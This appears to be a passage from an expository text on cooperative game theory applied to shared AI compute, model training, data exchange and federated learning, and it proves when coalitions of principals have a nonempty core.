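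Each pair of principals has one project, which needs both members. The projects of $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,1\}$ give $h$ to the principal named first and $l$ to the other, with $h > l > 0$. A principal gets 0 from a project she takes no part in, and 0 on her own. The highest payoff vector that every pair can secure for its members is $(l,l,l)$, so for these pairs Scarf's condition requires that the whole group can give everyone at least $l$.

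### One shared system

Suppose the group has one system that can run one project at a time, and a lottery chooses the project. If $p_{12}$, $p_{23}$ and $p_{31}$ are the probabilities, the expected payoffs are

$$x_1 = h p_{12} + l p_{31}, \qquad x_2 = h p_{23} + l p_{12}, \qquad x_3 = h p_{31} + l p_{23}.$$

A pair that leaves can build a system that runs its own project. The core is then nonempty exactly when $h \ge 2l$.

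If $h \ge 2l$, an equal lottery gives everyone $(h+l)/3$, which is at least $l$. No pair blocks it, because the principal named second would get only $l$ by leaving. The whole group cannot make everyone better off, because no lottery gives a total above $h+l$.

For the other direction, suppose a vector $x$ in the core gives principal 1 at least $h$. The lottery must then choose the project of $\{1,2\}$ for certain, which gives $(h,l,0)$, and $\{2,3\}$ blocks this. By symmetry, every principal gets less than $h$. Since $x_1 < h$ and $\{1,2\}$ does not block, $x_2 \ge l$. The other two pairs likewise require $x_3 \ge l$ and $x_1 \ge l$. The total is therefore at least $3l$ but at most $h+l$, so $h \ge 2l$.

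With payoffs $(2,1)$ the condition holds with equality, and $(1,1,1)$ is the only point in the core. With $(2, 1.5)$ the core is empty. The equal lottery now gives everyone about 1.17 instead of 1, but a pair that leaves can give its second member 1.5.

The threshold comes from the balancing weights, which are $1/2$ for each of the three pairs and add up to $3/2$. If each project could run with probability $1/2$, everyone would get $(h+l)/2$, which always exceeds $l$. But probabilities add up to 1, so each project can run with probability only $1/3$, and the payoffs fall by a third. The core is nonempty only if $h$ is high enough to make up for this loss.

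Under majority rule, the same payoffs gave an empty core even at $(2,1)$, because two principals could impose a lottery over all three objectives. Here, a pair that leaves has only its own project.

The principals' attitudes to risk can also affect whether the core is empty. Suppose the projects pay 2 million and 1 million, and each principal's utility is the square root of her payment in millions. Then $h$ is about 1.41 and $l$ is 1, so the core is empty, although it would be nonempty if utility were proportional to money.

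The lottery must be binding, like a rotation among the pairs, because some pair would gain by leaving after the draw. Before the draw, the principals therefore have to give up the option to leave, for example by handing over control of their hardware.

### Divisible computing power

Now suppose each principal brings one unit of computing power, a full project uses two, and a smaller project gives proportionally smaller benefits. A pair that leaves can run its project in full. All three together have enough for $3/2$ projects, which equals the sum of the balancing weights. They can run every project at half scale, which gives each principal $(h+l)/2$. This exceeds $l$ for any $h > l$, so no pair blocks it. It also uses all the computing power, so no other plan gives the group a higher total. With $(2,1.5)$, everyone gets 1.75 and the core is nonempty.

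In the single shared system, a pair lost no capacity by leaving, because the third principal's contribution did not let the group run more projects. Here, a pair that leaves takes only two thirds of the computing power with it.

Pooling may have overheads that reduce the group's capacity to $K$ projects. An equal division then gives each principal $K(h+l)/3$. With $(h,l) = (2,1.5)$, this is at least 1.5 when $K \ge 9/7$, so the group could lose up to a seventh of its computing power and still have a stable agreement.

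Benefits also need not be exactly proportional to scale. With diminishing returns, a half-scale project gives more than half the full benefits, which helps the group. If each half-scale project gives a fraction $f$ of the full benefits, running all three gives everyone at least $l$ when $f \ge l/(h+l)$. The minimum $f$ is $1/3$ for $(h,l)=(2,1)$ and $3/7$ for $(h,l)=(2,1.5)$.

When principals can also pay one another, this is a linear production game, a type of TU game studied by Guillermo Owen. A coalition's value in such a game is the optimal value of a linear programme in which the members' resources add up and every coalition has the same technology. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) uses this structure to prove that the game among operators who invest jointly always has a nonempty core. It also gives a core allocation, which pays each member for her resources at the dual programme's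 prices. In the cycle, two units of computing power earn $h+l$, so each principal receives $(h+l)/2$ for her unit. A pair that left would earn $h+l$, the same total its members already receive.

*Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) studies a network operator that pools idle computers in vehicles, and proves that the game is balanced for every realisation of the uncertain conditions. A coalition's value is the sum of its members' contributions, so the Bondareva–Shapley inequality holds with equality and the members never compete for the same capacity, unlike the pairs in the cycle.

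### Projects that harm an outsider

Suppose computing power is still divisible, with $h = 2$ and $l = 1$. Suppose also that running a project at full scale in the shared system lowers the third principal's payoff by $d$, and that smaller projects lower it proportionally less. For example, a system that wins customers for two firms might take them from the third. We assume that only principals who have joined the shared system suffer this loss, perhaps because they have given it access to their business. A principal on her own still gets 0, and a pair that leaves still gets 2 and 1. The core is then nonempty exactly when $d \le 1$.

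If all three projects run at half scale, each principal gets

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 - \tfrac12 d = \frac{3-d}{2}.$$

For $d \le 1$ this is at least 1, so no pair blocks. Each full project adds $3-d$ to the total, and the group can run at most $3/2$ projects, so no other plan has a higher total.

For the other direction, we prove that every unblocked vector has a total of at least 3. If every principal gets less than 2, each must get at least 1, since otherwise the pair in which she is named second would block. If someone gets at least 2, say principal 1, then principal 2 must get at least 2 or principal 3 at least 1, since otherwise the pair $\{2,3\}$ would block. Nobody gets less than 0, so the total is again at least 3. But for $d > 1$ the group's total is below 3, because $\tfrac32(3-d) < 3$ when $d$ is between 1 and 3, and no plan has a positive total for larger $d$, so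 the core is empty.

The game is also balanced exactly when $d \le 1$. The partition into $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ requires the group to match $(2,1,0)$. When $d = 1$, the group can match it by running the projects of $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,1\}$ at scales $13/14$, $3/14$ and $5/14$. The same scales give everyone at least as much when $d$ is smaller.

This result assumes that the whole group uses a single shared system. If the principals could draw lots to decide which pair leaves with its two units, each would have an expected payoff of $(2+1+0)/3 = 1$. For $d > 1$ the lottery is better than anything stable they could do in the shared system, and it is in the core however large $d$ is. When projects conflict, an agreement to build separate systems can be stable even though an agreement to share one is not.

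The assumption that leaving protects a principal also matters. Suppose $d = 1.5$ and the harm also reaches principals outside the system. Under Aumann's α reading, a principal alone can then guarantee herself only $-1.5$. The group can run the project of $\{3,1\}$ in full and the project of $\{1,2\}$ at half scale, which gives $(2, -1, 1.25)$. This is in the core because principal 1 already has the most that any pair can offer her, and principal 3 would get only 1 by leaving with principal 2. Principal 2 is worse off than if nobody had built a system, but she can't protect herself by leaving. The core may therefore be nonempty only because a principal can't escape harm.

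Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, proved that balanced games have a nonempty core under the α reading even when players' preferences are incomplete or contain cycles. One application is to preferences that come from voting. The result could help when a principal is a committee whose majority preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

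Economists studying pollution have also had to choose an assumption about how outsiders behave when a group of countries leaves an agreement. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* describes this behaviour as a long-disputed question. Under the behaviour assumed in that paper, the core is nonempty, and the proof constructs a stable agreement in which the countries coordinate their pollution cuts and pay one another.

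### The argument for harmless objectives

In the cycle, the game was balanced when computing power was divisible and no project harmed anyone. The same argument works for any number of principals and objectives.

Let $r^i$ be the list of resources that principal $i$ brings. A plan $z$ lists how far the system advances each objective, as nonnegative numbers. We make three assumptions:

- A coalition has the sum of its members' resources. If one plan is possible with resources $r$ and another with $r'$, then for any nonnegative $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the resources $\alpha r + \beta r'$ are enough to run the first plan at scale $\alpha$ and the second at scale $\beta$ together.
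- Each principal's utility $u_i(z)$ is concave, so an average of several plans gives her at least the average of their utilities.
- No objective harms anyone, so $u_i(z)$ never falls when the system advances an objective further.

A payoff vector $x$ is in $V(S)$ if $S$ has a possible plan $z$ with $u_i(z) \ge x_i$ for every member $i$. We also assume that utilities are continuous and that the possible plans for any given resources form a closed and bounded set, so that Scarf's standing assumptions hold.

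Take a balanced collection with weights $\lambda_S$ and a vector $x$ that all its coalitions can secure. Let $z_S$ be the plan that $S$ uses. The group can then use the plan

$$z = \sum_S \lambda_S z_S.$$

The plan needs no more than the group's resources, because

$$\sum_S \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} r^i = \sum_{i \in N} r^i.$$

Each principal's utility satisfies

$$u_i(z) \;\ge\; u_i\Big( \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S z_S \Big) \;\ge\; \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S\, u_i(z_S) \;\ge\; x_i.$$

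The first inequality drops the plans of coalitions that do not contain principal $i$, and it holds because those plans cannot harm her. The second follows from concavity, and the third holds because the weights on the coalitions that contain her sum to 1. The group can therefore secure $x$, so the game is balanced.

When an objective harms someone, the first inequality can fail. In the cycle, half-scale projects with her two partners give principal 1 a payoff of 1.5, and the half-scale project of $\{2,3\}$ lowers it by $d/2$. She still gets at least the 1 she needs as long as $d \le 1$, which is the threshold found above. With the single shared system, a different assumption fails. The group cannot run the averaged plan because it has no more capacity than a pair.

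In Shapley's proof for exchange economies, other coalitions' plans did not matter, because each trader's utility depended only on her own goods. An AI system's objective usually affects everyone who shares the system, so here we need an assumption about those effects. The effects can also be positive. If principal 1 gained from the project of $\{2,3\}$, the group would have more to spare. Shubik and Wooders (1983), in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, noted that most work on the core with external effects had covered only beneficial ones, citing Shapley and Shubik (1969), *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, among other papers.

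Principals may still want to leave if they expect to keep benefiting from what the others do. The argument above excludes this because $V(S)$ includes only what $S$ achieves with its own plan. This matches the α reading, since when no objective does harm, the worst thing outsiders can do to $S$ is to do nothing.

Shapley and Shubik proved a converse to Shapley's result for TU games. If every coalition's subgame has a nonempty core, the game can arise from an exchange economy with continuous, concave utilities for goods and money. So if a compute-sharing game with payments meets this condition, some market of divisible goods gives each coalition the same value as the game does.

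### Indivisible training runs

Training a model may require a minimum amount of computing power. Suppose again that three principals have one unit each. Two units are enough to train a model, and a third unit adds nothing.

If the model earns a single prize of 1, such as a contract that only one bidder can win, any two principals can take the prize and divide it. This is the prize game from the introduction, and its core is empty. Under the averaging argument, the group would train half a model for each of the three pairs, or $3/2$ models in total, but it can train only one.

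If everyone can have a free copy of the model and each copy is worth 1 to its owner, the core is nonempty. Any two principals can still train a model, but the group can give all three a copy, and no coalition can improve on $(1,1,1)$. Although training is as indivisible as before, a model trained by any pair can now also serve the third principal.

Free copies do not guarantee that everyone gets one. Without payments, $(1,1,0)$ is also in the core, because principals 1 and 2 already have their best possible outcome, so neither would gain by replacing the other with principal 3.

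Copying helps less if the owners of the copies compete. Suppose a model is worth 1 to each owner when two have it, but only $w \le 1$ to each when three do, and the owners can pay one another. Each pair can secure 2, so with weight $1/2$ on each of the three pairs, balancedness requires the whole group to secure at least 3. The group can secure only $3w$, so even slight competition from the third copy ($w < 1$) empties the core.

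If supplying computing power is costly, the core can be nonempty even when competition from a third owner lowers the value of each copy to $w$, because the group needs only two of the three units. If supplying a unit costs its owner $c < 1$, each pair can secure $2 - 2c$ and the group can secure $3w - 2c$, so the core is nonempty when $w \ge 1 - c/3$. With $c = 0.3$, for example, the core is nonempty if the third owner reduces the value of each copy by at most 10%.

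### Exchanging data

Data resembles a model that anyone can copy, since several organisations can train on the same data at once. Song and colleagues studied exchanges in which organisation $i$ lets organisation $j$ train on a fraction $x_{ij}$ of its data. Organisation $j$ does not see the data itself. It receives only gradients, which tell it how to adjust its own model, and it cannot pass on access to others. The utility of organisation $i$ is

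$$u_i(x) = p_i(\text{data received}) - c_i(\text{data shared}),$$

where $p_i$ is the benefit to its model and $c_i$ is the cost of sharing, such as a loss of privacy. The researchers assume that $p_i$ is concave, so each additional batch of data helps less, and that $c_i$ is convex, so each additional batch costs more to share. Costs behave in this way if, for example, an organisation shares its cheapest records first.

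Their proof that this game is balanced averages the exchanges. If coalition $S$ uses the fractions $x^S_{ij}$, the whole group uses

$$x_{ij} = \sum_{S \ni i,j} \lambda_S\, x^S_{ij}.$$

These fractions are at most 1 because each organisation's weights sum to 1. Each organisation receives and shares average amounts over its own coalitions, so it gets at least its required utility because its benefits are concave and its costs are convex. Exchanges between other organisations do not affect it, so no harm like $d$ can arise.

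Song and colleagues also show that both assumptions are necessary in general. In their main example, full exchanges between pairs give the payoffs of the three-player cycle divided by 8, so one organisation gets 0.25 and the other 0.125. An organisation benefits only from nearly complete datasets, and if it shares nearly all its data with two others, it loses far more than it could gain. So partial exchanges are useless, and at most one pair can profitably exchange at a time. In a ring, where each organisation shares with the next, one of the three ends up at $-0.125$ and leaves. For every exchange, some coalition can improve each member's utility by almost 0.125, so no exchange is even approximately stable. If gains and losses were instead both proportional to the amount of data exchanged, each organisation could exchange half its data with each of the others and get 0.1875.

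Variants of this example have an empty core when only the benefits or only the costs violate their assumption. Without either assumption, deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard. Even with linear benefits and convex costs, checking whether a proposed exchange is stable is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for any number of organisations.

When both assumptions hold, Song and colleagues use Scarf's lemma to find, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, an ε-core-stable exchange, in which no coalition can improve every member's utility by more than $\varepsilon$. As in the proof of Scarf's theorem, they replace each coalition's possible utilities with a finite list. They solve a concave optimisation problem for each point of a fine grid to determine whether it belongs on the list. Scarf's algorithm then finds weights on the resulting columns, and the weighted average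 of the corresponding exchanges is the solution. The organisations can carry out this average without rounding because a fraction of a dataset is usable, unlike a fraction of a partner.

The tests of the method used a map of New York's streets with about 4,400 junctions. Each simulated participant wanted to estimate the delays along one route and could exchange measurements with others whose routes overlapped with hers. The tests had up to 27 participants and considered only coalitions of three. Most of the time went into constructing the columns. In the slowest case with 27 participants, this took nearly three hours and the pivoting took two minutes. The algorithm needed 238 pivots on average and 1,434 at most. The paper's introduction describes the growth in pivots as linear, but its results section calls it "seemingly quadratic", so it is unclear from these tests how the method would perform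 with many more participants.

If participants lose nothing by sharing data, stability is easy to achieve, because no coalition can improve on everyone sharing everything. Akrami, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, therefore added a fairness condition, reciprocity, which requires each participant's benefit to equal the credit it earns for helping others. They proved that an exchange can be both stable and reciprocal if benefits and credits are continuous and never fall as participants share more data. Concavity is unnecessary because more data never harms anyone and participants do not have to divide a limited supply.

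Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, gave an algorithm that efficiently finds a stable and approximately reciprocal exchange when datasets overlap, so that each is worth less in combination with the others. The algorithm starts with everyone sharing everything, then reduces some shares to balance the credits, in an order that leaves at least one member of every coalition with full access to the other members' data. That member cannot gain by leaving, so the coalition cannot block the exchange. When datasets are worth more in combination, reducing one participant's share can also lower the credits of others, and even finding an approximate solution is PPAD-hard.

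Song and colleagues did not analyse competing organisations, but they suspect that stable exchanges are unlikely when two organisations can use shared data to take customers from a third. The thresholds for $d$ and $w$ suggest that stability depends on how large the loss is compared with the gains from cooperation.

### Stable coalitions in federated learning

In federated learning, participants usually train one common model, which may not suit those whose data differ from the rest. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) shows that, in its setting, the coalition of all participants is still stable if each has at most $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ samples, where $\mu_e$ measures the noise in the data and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the participants' true values differ. With few samples, noise is the main problem and everyone benefits from pooling. A participant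 with many samples can do better alone or in a smaller group, because the others' data pull the common model away from that participant's true value.

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* scales down a coalition's utility according to its size. It proves that a stable model exists if utilities are continuous and, for every weighted sum of the participants' utilities, the models that maximise it form a convex set. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which requires convex sets. Neural networks generally violate the convexity condition, because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. For more general utilities, the paper proves only a local form of stability.

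Participants can also split into groups that train separate models. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, studied how to pay them so that the groups are stable. Hasan used Nash stability, which requires only that no single participant gains by moving to another group or working alone. Unlike the core, it allows outcomes where several participants could gain by leaving together.

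Hasan trained image classifiers for every coalition of four participants with different mixes of images, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. On average, training one model for everyone gave a total surplus 26.4% below the best possible. In three of the five runs, the best arrangement was for everyone to train alone, and in the other two it was for one pair to train together and the other two participants to train alone. When each group divided its surplus equally, three of the five runs had no Nash-stable arrangement, so participants kept moving from group to group.

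His alternative assigns each pair of participants a fixed value, which both receive whenever they are in the same group. If a participant moves to a group where she gets more, the sum of these pair values over all groups rises by the amount she gains. Since every such move raises the sum and there are finitely many ways to form groups, the moves must stop at a Nash-stable arrangement. In the main experiment, the stable arrangement was also the best one in all five cases. When accuracy was worth less relative to costs, two cases did not meet the payment scheme's requirements, and in the others the stable arrangement fell up to 22.5% short of the best. The experiment covered only four participants and one image dataset. Hasan also assumes that groups do not affect one another, and notes that competition between them would require a model in which a group's value depends on how everyone else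 is grouped.

When the core is empty, the participants can still choose a division from the least core. A coalition's shortfall is the difference between what it could get by itself and what the division gives it, and the least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, developed a practical way to compute such payments for large federated-learning networks and tested it on intrusion detection. They write that minimising the largest shortfall ensures that nobody has an incentive to leave, but this is true only if the core is nonempty. In the prize game, the least core gives each player $1/3$, and any two could still gain a total of $1/3$ by leaving together.
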